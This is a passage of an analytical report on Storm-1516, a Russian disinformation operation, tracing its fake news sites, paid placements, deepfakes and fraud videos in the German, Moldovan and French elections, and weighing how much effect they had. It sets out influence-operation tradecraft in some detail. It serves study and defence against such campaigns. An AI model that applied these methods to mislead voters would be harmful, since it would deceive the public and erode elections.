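On 19 December 2024, Presseneu falsely reported that Germany planned to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers and offer 750,000 Kenyans a fast route to citizenship. The story distorted an agreement the two governments had made on 13 September, under which Germany would admit several thousand skilled Kenyans and Kenya would take back its citizens living in Germany illegally.

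Presseneu cited two established African outlets, Tuko in Kenya and The South African, which had both run the story as sponsored content. The South African had received 12,000 rand (about €620) for it. A man who said he was an intermediary told Correctiv that he had paid for the article "as part of a larger paid campaign," but did not reveal his client. The operators had used paid content in Nigeria the same way for the Cartier story.

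Within hours, influencers were sharing the Presseneu article on X and Telegram. One was Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian activist whose Telegram channel has more than 180,000 subscribers. More than 50,000 users saw Lipp's post, according to Šlerka. Sadeghi, who debunked the story for NewsGuard, found versions in English, French, German and Chinese with millions of views in total. Many of those views must have come from people who could not vote in Germany.

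Correctiv found that the same few people were often the first to share the operation's German stories. Besides Lipp, they included Michael Wittwer, a former candidate for a far-right party in Chemnitz, and Jovica Jović, a pro-Russian activist. All had some connection to R-FBI, although Jović said the foundation had used a video of his without permission.

It is not known whether anyone paid them. Jović and Alena Dirksen, another regular sharer, both denied having received an offer. In early December, an anonymous right-wing influencer called "Ganesha" claimed to have turned down paid advertising from a "patriotic shop" and so to have avoided sharing what was almost certainly a fake about Habeck. Days later, "Ganesha" shared the Kenya article and joked that neither Putin, Mossad nor Trump had paid for the post. This is weaker evidence of payment than in the American case, where the owner of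 AlphaFox admitted taking money.

### Accusations against Green, FDP and CDU politicians

Storm-1516 had produced some German stories before the coalition fell. In July 2024, a fake newspaper, the "Berliner Wochenzeitung", falsely reported that someone had thrown a pig's head wrapped in a Palestinian flag into a Berlin mosque. In August, another fake site falsely claimed that the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, had met a male escort on trips to Africa. The site had misspelled its own name, and its source for the claim was an advertisement in a Nigerian newspaper. Posts repeating the claim were still circulating on X in January 2025, long after fact-checkers had debunked it.

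A deepfake video targeted Marcus Faber, an FDP politician who chaired parliament's defence committee. In it, a former defence adviser from Faber's office appeared to say that Faber was a Russian agent, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). The accusation was false, and an odd one to make against a politician known for wanting to arm Ukraine. Faber told Correctiv, "I would have expected more sophistication from Russian propaganda." The operators released the video on 5 November, one day before the coalition collapsed, and Correctiv thinks the timing may explain why hardly anyone noticed it.

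The false claim against Habeck, the economy minister and the Greens' leading candidate, spread much further. By early December, an article and video had appeared accusing him of abusing a young woman years earlier. Sadeghi called the claim baseless. ISD noted that it resembled the fabrications about Tim Walz, which the operators had released less than two months before.

*Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, by Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari, tracked Telegram links to the operation's German sites from July 2024 to 23 January 2025 and counted 692 posts in 395 channels and groups. A third of the posts (228) linked to the Habeck article. Most of the channels were far-right or devoted to conspiracy theories, so the story was reaching people who were already unlikely to vote Green.

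The CDU was the other main target. An R-FBI video made false abuse allegations against Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission and a former CDU minister. ISD also mentions false abuse claims against Armin Laschet of the CDU and Janine Wissler of the Left party. It attributes them to Storm-1516 and R-FBI in one passage and to Matryoshka in another, so it is safer not to count them among Storm-1516's fabrications.

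R-FBI also falsely claimed that the Greens and Ukraine were recruiting young people and migrants to commit crimes in Germany and blame them on the AfD. Stephan Protschka, an AfD member of parliament, shared the claim on Facebook, X and Telegram, and three of the party's district associations shared his Facebook post. His X post had about 5,400 views by 9 February. As a member of parliament, Protschka gave the claim an endorsement that an anonymous website could not, but the audience was small.

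### Ballots without the AfD

In the last days of the campaign, the operators turned to false claims of election fraud, as they had in the United States. Several videos falsely claimed that ballots in Leipzig left out the AfD. Others purported to show people in Hamburg shredding ballots marked for the party. The plots closely followed that of the Bucks County video about torn Trump ballots, with AfD voters as the victims.

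Both cities said the videos were fake, and the Federal Returning Officer, who oversees national elections, confirmed that the ballots were not genuine. AFP's fact-checkers published an image of a forged ballot beside a real one. On 19 February, Correctiv reported that pro-Russian accounts were spreading the Leipzig videos. Correctiv and Gnida Project traced them to Storm-1516 through the accounts' earlier posts and their links to its websites.

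On 21 February, two days before the vote, R-FBI also falsely claimed that the Greens were planning electoral fraud. By then, the news magazine Der Spiegel had reported that investigators suspected a Russian campaign was behind the ballot videos, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia spreads fake videos to sway German elections toward pro-Russian AfD*.

The ballot videos show that Correctiv's exposure of the websites had done little to limit the operators. A fake newspaper site helps when an old scandal needs a source, but a clip of someone shredding paper can be posted directly on X. The stories about Habeck and Merz might have put off Green or CDU voters, whereas the ballot videos were more likely to anger people who already supported the AfD, which ISD thinks was their purpose.

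### Warnings before the vote, attribution ten months later

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, warned in November 2024 that foreign states might try to influence the election. In January it declined to comment on Correctiv's findings about the campaign, but a spokesperson said that registering domains in advance was a known tactic of Russian influence operatives. In a survey of more than 1,000 eligible voters by the digital industry association Bitkom, nearly 90 percent believed that foreign actors were trying to influence the election through social media.

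On 21 February, the interior ministry said there were indications that the Leipzig and Hamburg videos were linked to Storm-1516, according to Dawn's *Germany warns of Russian disinformation targeting election* (2025). A ministry spokesman said the campaigns were "quite targeted at the parliamentary elections" but had not reached a wide audience. The warning came before the vote and two days after Correctiv's report. The ministry did not formally blame the Russian state, whereas the US agencies had done so within a day of the Bucks County video.

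On 12 December 2025, the German foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and said it could "now state definitively" that Russia was behind the Storm-1516 campaign (Euronews, 2025). The ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, cited an analysis by the intelligence services. The ministry also accused Russia of a 2024 cyberattack on German air traffic control.

Germany clearly accused Russia of the election campaign, but reports differ on what it said about the GRU. According to Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), Giese said there was clear evidence that the GRU was involved in both incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reported more cautiously that investigators believed the GRU had tried to influence the election. The statement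 quoted by Euronews names only Russia.

The Russian embassy denied the accusations, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Germany promised to support new European sanctions against individuals and said EU countries would monitor Russian diplomats' travel within the Schengen area from January. Sinan Selen, the head of the BfV, described the network behind the campaign as a mix of pro-Russian influencers, conspiracy theories and far-right circles.

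By the time of the attribution, Merz had become chancellor and the operators' main German target. Huet and colleagues describe a copy of the Daily Express website that on 26 November 2025 falsely accused him of injuring a British airport worker with his private plane. The story drew 7.8 million views in four days, although the airport said no such accident had happened. Alliance4Europe's *Pressure on Germany's federal government* (2026) reports that Russian operations also spread a false claim in October 2026 that Merz had suffered a stroke, a month after state elections that a different operation, Matryoshka, had targeted.

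### Did the fakes help the AfD double its vote?

The AfD won 20.8 percent of the vote, up from 10.4 percent in 2021, and came second to the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, which together won 28.5 percent. Some coverage of Bloomberg's investigation suggests that Storm-1516's stories helped boost the AfD. May (2025), in *Russia tried to influence Germany's election. Which country is the next target?*, also mentions the doubled vote share alongside disinformation used to favour the Kremlin.

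Most of the AfD's rise in the polls came before Storm-1516's campaign in Germany. National polls put the party at around 20 percent in the summer of 2023, before Storm-1516's first known fabrication. It reached about 22 percent in early 2024, won 15.9 percent in the European election that June, and was polling at roughly 18 percent when the coalition collapsed. The party was therefore polling at about double its 2021 election result more than a year before the operators registered their German newspapers. That leaves a rise of two or three percentage points during the campaign to explain.

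Other events could easily account for a rise of that size. Attacks in Aschaffenburg and Munich, in which the suspects were foreigners, kept migration in the news. The CDU and CSU proposed a bill to tighten migration policy and accepted the AfD's votes for it, which broke a long-standing taboo against cooperation with the far right. Elon Musk endorsed the AfD and hosted a live conversation with its leader, Alice Weidel, on X.

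The Greens, whom the operators attacked most persistently, won 11.6 percent, close to their November polling. The CDU and CSU lost several points over the same period, which would fit a successful smear campaign, but the row over the migration bill is at least as good an explanation.

Smirnova and colleagues studied 12 false or propagandistic items from Storm-1516 and R-FBI that appeared between 5 November and 9 February. According to the platforms' own figures, 157 posts promoting them had at least 25 million views, but ISD counted only about 9,750 interactions with those posts, or one for roughly every 2,500 views. For comparison, Protschka's post on X had about one repost for every 27 views.

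Many of the videos' views may have been fake. A TikTok account named "Jens Menke" posted four of the videos, which received 3.9 million views in total, 1.7 million of them on one video. The account's usual posts, screen recordings of RT articles, attracted few viewers. ISD also describes an influencer account whose videos gained a steady 1,000 views an hour while online. Real audiences don't watch at such a regular rate, because people sleep and lose interest. The account disappeared after researchers reported it.

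Another figure differed widely between reports. An X account that claimed to represent the AfD in central Hamburg shared an R-FBI video about aid to Ukraine. ISD pointed out that the local party's website listed a different account. Smirnova and colleagues recorded 391 views on 9 February, while ISD later reported 2.6 million. The video may have taken off late, somebody may have inflated the count, or the two figures may refer to different copies.

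The Jerusalem Post reported a much larger total, about 2.5 million interactions, but that figure also covers Matryoshka and Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that clones real news sites. More than 6,000 automated accounts reposted Matryoshka's material, so the total is a poor measure of how many Germans engaged with Storm-1516.

The fakes may still have changed some votes. Most people who watch a video never like or share it, and the count of 25 million views ended before the ballot videos appeared. But the AfD gained more than five million votes compared with 2021, and the available evidence falls far short of showing that 12 stories, which circulated largely among people who already sympathised with the party, caused a gain of that size.

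A suspected Russian operation did reach the wider German public during the campaign, but it involved physical vandalism. In December 2024, vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with construction foam and left stickers of Habeck on the cars. Bild, one of Germany's biggest newspapers, and other outlets blamed climate activists, and this account went unchallenged for days. In February, it emerged that German security services suspected Russia of hiring the vandals.

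## Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025

By the summer of 2025, Storm-1516's operators had turned to Moldova, a former Soviet republic of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine. The country elected a new parliament on 28 September. The main question was whether the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which President Maia Sandu founded, would keep its majority.

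Sandu had won a second term in late 2024 with about 55 percent of the vote. In a referendum held at the same time, voters narrowly endorsed EU membership, which the government hoped to achieve by 2030. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) describes the parliamentary vote as effectively Russia's last chance to slow or stop Moldova's accession.

### How researchers traced the campaign

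The most detailed study comes from Alliance4Europe and partner groups. *Still marching on(line)* (Nazari, Buziashvili et al.) lists 17 stories that began to spread between 19 June and 23 September, and attributes 12 to Storm-1516 and five to R-FBI.

On 4 August, Daniel Gugger, a German-language conspiracy theorist, shared an article on X from a new site called EU Files. Gugger had already spread Storm-1516's stories during the German election campaign, including the false claim against Robert Habeck. gnidaproject found posts on Gugger's Telegram channel that came directly from the personal account of Simeon Boikov, who had paid an American to post the fake video of a Haitian voter.

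The operators had registered EU Files on 31 July and published around 200 articles there by 5 August. The researchers checked them all and found only one original, the article Gugger had shared. It accused PAS of corruption and included a video with a computer-generated voice. The other articles were rewritten news stories, and two AI detectors flagged all ten articles in a random sample. The bylines used the names of journalists at Digi24, a Romanian news outlet. The operators stopped updating the site a day after the corruption story appeared.

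The researchers then listed the X accounts that had reposted the article and searched for other material about Moldova that those accounts had shared since 19 June. The accounts had repeatedly posted the same videos with little or no change to the text. Those posts led to more sites built like EU Files, most of which contained a lot of filler and one invented story.

Attribution based on the accounts that spread a story can pick up other people's work. REST Media, an anonymous "analytical" website, promoted itself through Storm-1516's distribution network for so long that gnidaproject at first thought John Mark Dougan might be behind it. DFRLab then connected it to the pro-war channel Rybar and a Serbian blogger, who acknowledged an integral role. The attribution to Storm-1516 is therefore strongest for stories that had their own fake site, and weaker for videos linked to the operation only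 by the accounts that shared them.

The English-language sites included a copy of the website of the celebrity magazine OK!, an invented LGBT publication called Proud Europe, and GB Reporter, which had a British flag in its logo and more than 800 filler articles. Another was a near-copy of PAS's campaign site. Eight more sites were in Romanian, and each carried three or four of the stories.

gnidaproject later counted at least 175 sites with Romanian or Moldovan web addresses, all launched between early July and mid-August. Of these, 75 clearly promoted Storm-1516 stories. The purpose of the other 100 is less certain, but they seem to have promoted Moldova24, a pro-Kremlin television network, and similar outlets.

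### The false stories about Sandu and PAS

R-FBI's supposed investigations came first. On 31 May, the website VT Foreign Policy republished one that falsely accused Sandu of involvement in trafficking Ukrainian orphans. On 19 June it republished another that falsely claimed Sandu and political allies had earned at least $4.5 billion from drugs, weapons and modern slavery. Recorded Future thinks R-FBI used VT because social networks were limiting the reach of links to its own site.

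On 1 July, R-FBI published what it said was a secret decree allowing Moldovan police to kill citizens without punishment. Recorded Future found no such decree on the president's website and noticed that the document had an off-centre header and a misaligned article.

The foundation's experts were also unconvincing. Dmitry Sorokin, who chairs a Russian-Moldovan friendship centre, commented on the exploitation of minors, corruption in PAS, and drug and weapons smuggling. Nazari and colleagues suspect that somebody gave him scripts for these very different subjects.

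On 30 July, the fake OK! site falsely reported that Sandu had paid $400,000 for sperm obtained illegally from gay celebrities. The journalist whose byline appeared on the article denied writing it. Rusu (2025) followed the story across platforms and languages in *O amplă campanie de dezinformare fără scrupule o țintește pe Maia Sandu*, a report for the Moldovan think tank WatchDog.MD.

At least 26 X accounts posted it in nearly identical words, often tagging Moldovan and EU institutions. The most viewed post had 190,000 views. Mash, a Russian Telegram channel with more than three million subscribers, also posted it. Russian news sites reported it to domestic readers. The Pravda network, a group of sites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material, carried it in English, French, Romanian and Russian. TikTok videos repeated it in English and Azerbaijani.

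Rusu suspected Doppelgänger because the article appeared on a cloned site registered with an untraceable email address, but both features would fit several Russian operations. The Gnida Project and Nazari and colleagues attributed the story to Storm-1516, which is more likely given the AI-written filler and the accounts that spread the story. Sandu's opponents had already made false claims about her sexuality in the 2016 presidential campaign, before either operation began.

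On 4 August, EU Files published a story falsely alleging that PAS leaders had sold Moldova's electricity in return for a €15 million donation. The story involved a nonexistent Romanian mining company. At least 30 X accounts shared it within a few hours, most with the same English-language video and a link to the site in a second post.

On 18 August the operators turned to claims of election fraud. In a video that was probably staged, a supposed election worker in Chișinău, the capital, appeared with ballots already marked for PAS and claimed to be acting on orders from the government and Sandu. The worker spoke Romanian, but the subtitles and accompanying posts were in English. At least 19 accounts shared the video over three days, and one post by IvankaNews_, a fan account for Ivanka Trump, had 2.4 million views.

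Bloomberg found that one post with a false story about Sandu had at least 2.3 million views. The Ukrainian Week reported in June 2026 that the post was still on X without a warning label, but did not identify the story. It may have been the IvankaNews_ post, which had a similar number of views. However, that post's recorded total was already slightly above 2.3 million in 2025, and view counts do not normally fall, so Bloomberg may have meant another post.

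In September, several stories exploited fears that Moldova would be drawn into the war. On 4 September, the operators began spreading a false claim that Sandu had declared a military emergency and banned men aged 25 to 50 from leaving the country. Six days later, another story falsely claimed that Britain was planning an attack by Ukrainian troops on Transnistria, the breakaway region where Russia keeps about 1,500 soldiers.

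On 18 September, the copy of PAS's campaign site published invented promises to raise income tax and the retirement age, conscript women and lengthen military service. At least 14 X accounts shared the story, but it got only several hundred thousand views. It could have been more damaging than the celebrity story if it had reached Moldovan voters, since people who like Sandu might still vote against her party if they thought it would raise the retirement age.

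The final stories followed the pattern of the American and German campaigns. On 22 September, the operators falsely claimed that Moldovans voting by post from the United States had received ballots that left out two opposition parties. A video released on 27 September, the day before the vote, purported to show somebody using a bucket to burn ballots with the "wrong" votes.

gnidaproject found three more fakes on election day, including a supposed bus carrying people from one polling station to another and a report of repeat voting in Verona, Italy. It attributes these three to Storm-1516 only with low confidence. The photos in the Verona story were not from election day, according to one of the researchers who worked on the Alliance4Europe study.

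### Readers abroad and voters at home

Much of this material was plainly meant for people outside Moldova. Nazari and colleagues list 40 recurring accounts. Thirty posted in English, five in Russian and none in Romanian, and three were fan accounts for Donald or Ivanka Trump. The stories about LGBT issues and rigged elections suited conservative and far-right readers in the United States and Europe, particularly Trump's supporters.

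The aim was probably to make Western governments less willing to support Moldova, just as similar stories had been meant to weaken support for aid to Ukraine. Rusu also concluded that the celebrity story's audience was abroad at that stage, based on the sites and accounts that carried it. Moldova's state centre against disinformation later cited Storm-1516 as an example of manipulation that targets the EU public, according to Moldpres' *CCSCD report*.

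The Alliance4Europe study is less consistent about the intended audience than its summary suggests. It first says the content focused on Western audiences, but later calls Moldovan citizens the primary target. The 75 Romanian-language sites show that the operators wanted some readers in Moldova or Romania. Russian-language posts could also reach Moldovans, most of whom speak Russian.

The two audiences also overlap. Moldovans abroad cast about a fifth of the votes in the October 2024 election and strongly favoured Sandu. A story about postal ballots in the United States or polling stations in Verona might discourage some of them from voting or lead others to distrust the result. But English-language fan accounts for American politicians would be an unlikely way to reach Moldovans in Italy, so targeting the diaspora probably explains only a small part of the campaign.

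Maitland and colleagues counted 17.7 million views on X for Storm-1516's Moldova stories, which appeared in 2,842 posts. Nazari and colleagues counted roughly 45 million views for the X posts they examined, probably in part because they included R-FBI's stories. Even the lower figure is more than seven views for every person in Moldova, which makes more sense if most viewers were outside the country or were not real people.

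Engagement was low again. The video of marked ballots had several million views but only around 10,000 likes and a few hundred reposts. Two posts had 266 and 90 quote posts that appeared to come from spam accounts, though the researchers could not test for such activity systematically. R-FBI's false story that Sandu had sent Moldovan criminals to Ukraine as executioners did somewhat better, with more than four million views and consistently more reposts than Storm-1516's own material.

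The stories also reached people through AI chatbots. Maitland and colleagues asked the largest chatbots about the false claims and received inaccurate answers more than a third of the time.

### Other Russian efforts around the vote

Several other Russian efforts targeted Moldovan voters more directly, the largest of them through payments. Russia spent hundreds of millions of dollars on buying votes, with part of the money coming from the exiled Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor, and paid hundreds of Orthodox priests to recruit voters, according to a New York Times investigation excerpted in Internazionale's *Interferenze russe* (2026).

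The same investigation describes camps in Serbia where instructors linked to the GRU taught recruits to break through police lines and set buildings on fire. Ukrainian intelligence says a GRU unit paid for Storm-1516's servers, but the camps and the fake websites could be separate operations even if the GRU sponsored both. The Kremlin denies interfering in Moldova.

Local networks dominated TikTok, and their views should not be counted in Storm-1516's total. *The infrastructure of an information war* (Voinea, 2025) counted 9,882 videos from monitored networks between 1 and 23 September, with 93.1 million views. In one Russia-linked network, described in DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025), managers told paid participants which hashtags to use, had them all post at the same time and collected links through a Telegram bot to check the work. For one such exercise, they promised an iPhone to the participants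 with the most views.

Matryoshka ran its own campaign against Sandu. *Russia’s Latest Target* (Maitland, Roache and Lee, 2025) counted 39 false claims about Moldova in three months, after none in the whole previous year. In July, Matryoshka released deepfakes of a government spokesman responding to accusations that Matryoshka had invented. Recorded Future found no evidence that Matryoshka and R-FBI coordinated or promoted each other's stories.

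A third operation, Undercut, which Recorded Future attributes to the Russian company Social Design Agency, posted Romanian-language videos on TikTok. One had more than 113,000 views. The biggest Storm-1516 posts had far more, but a Romanian-speaking audience was much more likely to include Moldovan voters. Europa Liberă Moldova's *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit Claude* reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova allegedly used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to produce propaganda against Sandu before the election.

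Shortly before the vote, Bloomberg reported on a leaked Kremlin plan that listed TikTok, Telegram and Facebook as the platforms for disinformation. After the election, Sandu listed the same three platforms and Instagram as the places where Russian-controlled networks had targeted Moldovans, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan president says Kremlin used disinformation at parliamentary elections*. Neither list includes X, where Storm-1516 was most active.

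### The response and the result

Moldovan authorities concentrated on the domestic networks. *Foreign and domestic* (Buziashvili, 2026) reports that in August police asked for the removal of 443 TikTok channels they suspected of spreading disinformation, but about 95 percent of the requests failed. Shortly before the vote, police targeted more than 100 people in raids and detained dozens over an alleged Russian-backed plot to cause mass unrest, according to The Record. The authorities also seized about $302,000 in raids on alleged money-laundering schemes and shut down a media outlet they accused of spreading propaganda linked to Shor.

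The EU had sanctioned R-FBI on 15 July, the same day two of its false stories about PAS began to spread. The sanctions freeze its assets and, according to the European Commission, also prohibit hosting its content or distributing it on social media. Nazari and colleagues argue that platforms carrying R-FBI and Storm-1516 stories are therefore breaking EU law. The argument is stronger for stories from R-FBI, which the sanctions name, than for those that appeared only on anonymous Storm-1516 sites.

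The researchers also asked Hostinger, which had registered or hosted several of the sites, for help. The company acknowledged their email but did not follow up with them. Most of the 175 Romanian and Moldovan sites went offline in the days before the election, after many had published their stories.

PAS won 50.20 percent of the vote and kept its majority, so it could govern without a coalition. By 3 September, Recorded Future had found little evidence that Russian influence operations were changing voters' behaviour, but six of the 17 stories in the Alliance4Europe study appeared after that date. Buziashvili credits Moldova's institutions with limiting foreign influence to some degree. That assessment covers both police action and measures against online networks, so it provides little evidence about Storm-1516 specifically.

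The victory is also a poor measure of the campaign's effect, because the campaign was aimed largely at foreigners. A story that changed no votes in Moldova could still make American or German readers less willing to support the country, but nobody has measured that effect.

After the vote, Storm-1516 stopped targeting Moldova almost immediately. gnidaproject found only one more campaign, on 9 October, which used edited dashcam footage to suggest irregularities at polling stations in Verona. The operators continued to target Ukraine and Armenia. Matryoshka also almost stopped its work on Moldova within a few days, and Social Design Agency practically ended its own.

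This abrupt stop suggests that the operators cared more about the election than the Western readership alone would imply. If they had mainly wanted to weaken foreign support for Moldova, they would have had good reason to continue while Sandu's government pursued EU membership.

Other networks continued to operate between October and December, when inauthentic accounts published 5,588 posts that drew about 50 million views, according to Moldpres' *CCSCD findings networks of inauthentic social media accounts mobilized after elections*.

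## France: the 2024 snap election, the 2026 municipal vote and the 2027 presidential race

Storm-1516 stopped targeting Moldova within days of the vote there, but it has repeatedly returned to France. Its operators copied a coalition's website during the 2024 snap parliamentary election and a candidate's website before the March 2026 municipal elections. In the summer of 2026 they began targeting contenders for the presidential election on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Between these votes they attacked President Emmanuel Macron and his wife, Brigitte.

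### A fake coalition website in June 2024

Macron dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June 2024, after his camp did badly in the European Parliament election, and called a snap election for 30 June and 7 July. Storm-1516 had already targeted the European election. On 26 May it released a YouTube video in which a fake German Greens activist falsely accused Ursula von der Leyen of helping a Russian metals company evade EU sanctions.

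On 19 June, ten days after the dissolution, the operators registered ensemble-24.fr, which closely resembled ensemble-2024.fr, the real site of Macron's centrist coalition Ensemble. They copied the coalition's design and falsely promised a "Macron bonus" of €100 to people who voted for Ensemble. The French already used that name for a real tax-free bonus that employers could pay their staff. To claim the money, voters were supposed to email their social security number.

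The email address on the site belonged to Renaissance, Macron's party, so anyone who believed the offer would have sent their personal data there. The operators had no obvious way to collect the numbers, so identity theft was probably not their aim. The site made the coalition look as if it was buying votes.

VIGINUM traced the site through its two IP addresses, which were also linked to the "Berliner Wochenzeitung", one of the operation's fake German newspapers. Nearby addresses hosted other CopyCop sites, including one named after a casino hotel, which recalls the false story that Zelensky had bought a casino in Cyprus. Shared hosting can be a coincidence, since hosting companies often put unrelated customers side by side, but investigations by Microsoft and Recorded Future also pointed to CopyCop's operators, and VIGINUM attributed the site to them with high confidence.

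This was the only operation VIGINUM attributed to Storm-1516 in the snap election, compared with at least 12 in the American campaign later that year. The three weeks between the dissolution and the first round left little time for others, and the United States mattered more to the war in Ukraine.

The left-wing New Popular Front won the most seats on 7 July, followed by Ensemble and the far-right National Rally (RN), which had led in the first round. Nobody has measured whether the fake site reduced Ensemble's vote, but Ensemble won more seats than most polls had predicted.

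The French government formally condemned the operation on 6 May 2025, ten months after the vote. The Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) singled out the snap election as an example of interference and called Russia's conduct "unworthy of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council."

### False stories about the Macrons

Many of the operation's French stories had no connection to a vote. In December 2024, a video falsely suggested that French police had released a Chadian migrant accused of rape. In another fake video the following month, supposed members of the Syrian Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham threatened to burn down Notre-Dame cathedral unless France freed the man who had attacked a basilica in Nice in 2020.

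NewsGuard counted five major Storm-1516 hoaxes about France between December 2024 and March 2025, with 55.8 million views and nearly 39,000 shares, according to Daly's article *Fake News Flooding Europe?* for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. There was only about one share for every 1,400 views, so the view count is a poor guide to how many people saw the hoaxes, as it was in Germany.

The best-documented story about Brigitte Macron appeared on 1 July 2025 under the name of Audrey Parmentier, a reporter for the French outlet StreetPress who also writes for Le Monde. It falsely claimed that a surgeon named François Faivre had killed himself after promising to reveal that the first lady had undergone gender surgery. Investigators found no record of such a surgeon, and the story's photograph was a Getty stock image. The accompanying video combined years-old AFP footage with AI-generated voices,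 and a woman posed as Faivre's sister in a fake interview.

Parmentier had nothing to do with the article. She discovered that the fake site had been using her name and photograph since March, and sought legal action. The Gnida Project traced the story to Storm-1516 and said the operation had not impersonated real, living journalists before. The operators also used the identities of journalists from the celebrity magazines Public and Voici. They used the same tactic in Moldova a month later.

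Using a real journalist's name helps the operators because a suspicious reader who searches for Parmentier finds a real reporter with published work. A search for one of DC Weekly's invented writers would have turned up nothing. Parmentier also had to deal with the damage to her reputation.

Rumours about Brigitte Macron's gender had circulated in France for several years before this story, so the operators only had to add a supposed witness and a death. Daly lists two other false stories: that she is a blood relative of her husband, and that he owes the presidency to a CIA mind-control plot. None of the three was tied to an election.

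In February 2026, the operators falsely linked Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender. They used a fake version of the news site France-Soir, along with doctored screenshots of emails supposedly from the US Justice Department, then promoted the story on X (Laborde, 2026, *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?*). VIGINUM attributed the story to Storm-1516 the same month.

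The Epstein story came out a few weeks before the municipal elections, but Macron was not a candidate and there is no sign that the operators had that vote in mind. He also cannot stand in 2027, because he will have served two consecutive terms. The promised "Macron bonus" was the only false story about the president clearly tied to a vote, and it targeted the coalition more than Macron personally.

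### The Paris mayoral race and three other operations

France held municipal elections on 15 and 22 March 2026. The government expected interference, and on 7 January it set up an election-protection network, the RCPE. The network brings together VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the government's general secretariat, the regulators for broadcasting and campaign finance, and an ethics committee. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), VIGINUM's parent body, runs the network.

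Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, explained the network at a closed parliamentary hearing on 28 April. According to the published record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026), Roche had borrowed several principles from Canada. The network started work before any crisis, met every week from early February and published a bulletin every Friday, even when it had found nothing.

Storm-1516 made a copy of the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a centre-right candidate for mayor of Paris, that gave a misleading version of his programme. In early March, before the first round, VIGINUM publicly accused a Russian group tied to military intelligence of being behind the site, according to AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026).

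VIGINUM could act so fast because it knew the operation well. Its head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said at the hearing that his staff can sometimes link a new case to a known group within six hours, but that a new group may take two and a half months. The fake site also closely resembled the one from 2024, though it was for a candidate instead of a coalition.

Bournazel was an odd target because the mayor of Paris has no say over aid to Ukraine and he was not one of the two leading candidates in the race, which the Socialist Emmanuel Grégoire won. He may have been targeted because he belongs to Horizons, the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe, whom Storm-1516 targeted four months later. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, gave a more general explanation in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (Pédech, 2026), an interview for the French think tank IRIS. In Dhiver's view, the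 pro-Russian operators are trying to get people to talk about their stories rather than believe them, and this talk makes it harder for the public to tell true from false.

Euronews reported that by early April the network had identified four suspected foreign operations. Roche spoke of "four or five" later that month because officials were still discussing how to count them, but the final count in the June report was four. Only the Bournazel site came from Storm-1516. Matryoshka, the other pro-Russian operation, spread fake election reports under the names of BFM TV, RTL, Le Monde, NewsGuard and Euronews.

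The two remaining operations were new to VIGINUM. The first, which it named Hydras Danbau, used 73 French-language websites and more than 100 Facebook pages to publish divisive content and target candidates. The second, Rokh Solis, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI) and several of its candidates. In Marseille, QR codes on posters led to an anonymous blog that made accusations against the party's candidate, Sébastien Delogu, who called them defamatory. VIGINUM found that an actor in Israel was involved in Rokh Solis and saw similarities with the work of Blackcore, an Israeli company. It could not identify who had commissioned the campaign.

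Officials judged that few people had seen any of the four. Dhiver said they had not spread beyond the operators' own accounts and sites, and VIGINUM did not think they had distorted the information available to citizens. Roche added that only a court can decide whether interference has made an election unfair. His staff instead measure visibility with an indicator called Vigiscore, which tracks how widely an operation spreads and on how many platforms.

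The Bournazel site's low visibility is good evidence that it did not swing the vote in a city of two million people. Low visibility is weaker evidence that a campaign had no effect on a close local race, where a few hundred votes can decide the result and national indicators would not detect a rumour spread through posters and private messages.

### The first targets for 2027

On 11 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu warned of serious threats of interference in the presidential election (franceinfo, *Sébastien Lecornu évoque des "menaces lourdes" d'ingérences sur la présidentielle*, 2026). The government also promised VIGINUM more resources (Paquette, *Ingérences étrangères*, 2026).

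The first attack on a declared candidate came less than six weeks later. On 21 July, French services detected posts with false claims about Philippe's health. They attributed the posts to Storm-1516, according to InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), which relays a report in Le Figaro. The claims did not spread far and were fairly easy to refute.

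Around the end of July, the services found a more elaborate campaign against Raphaël Glucksmann, a left-wing member of the European Parliament who was expected to run. A website imitating the online outlet Blast published a false story about a plot to boost his candidacy, with forged documents, AI-cloned voices and what Glucksmann called a "completely fake video". A French security source attributed the story to Storm-1516 in comments to AFP on 4 August, reported in The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026).

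Glucksmann had made the attack public himself the night before. He said the SGDSN had warned him and linked the attack to the GRU, according to 24matins' *Glucksmann dénonce une manœuvre russe autour de la campagne 2027* (2026).

The campaign also targeted Glucksmann's partner, the television presenter Léa Salamé, and Edwy Plenel, a co-founder of the investigative site Mediapart, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate*. That summary is AI-generated, so it is not strong evidence on the details. The targeting is plausible, though, because the story alleged a plot to promote a politician, and two prominent journalists could have been presented as participants.

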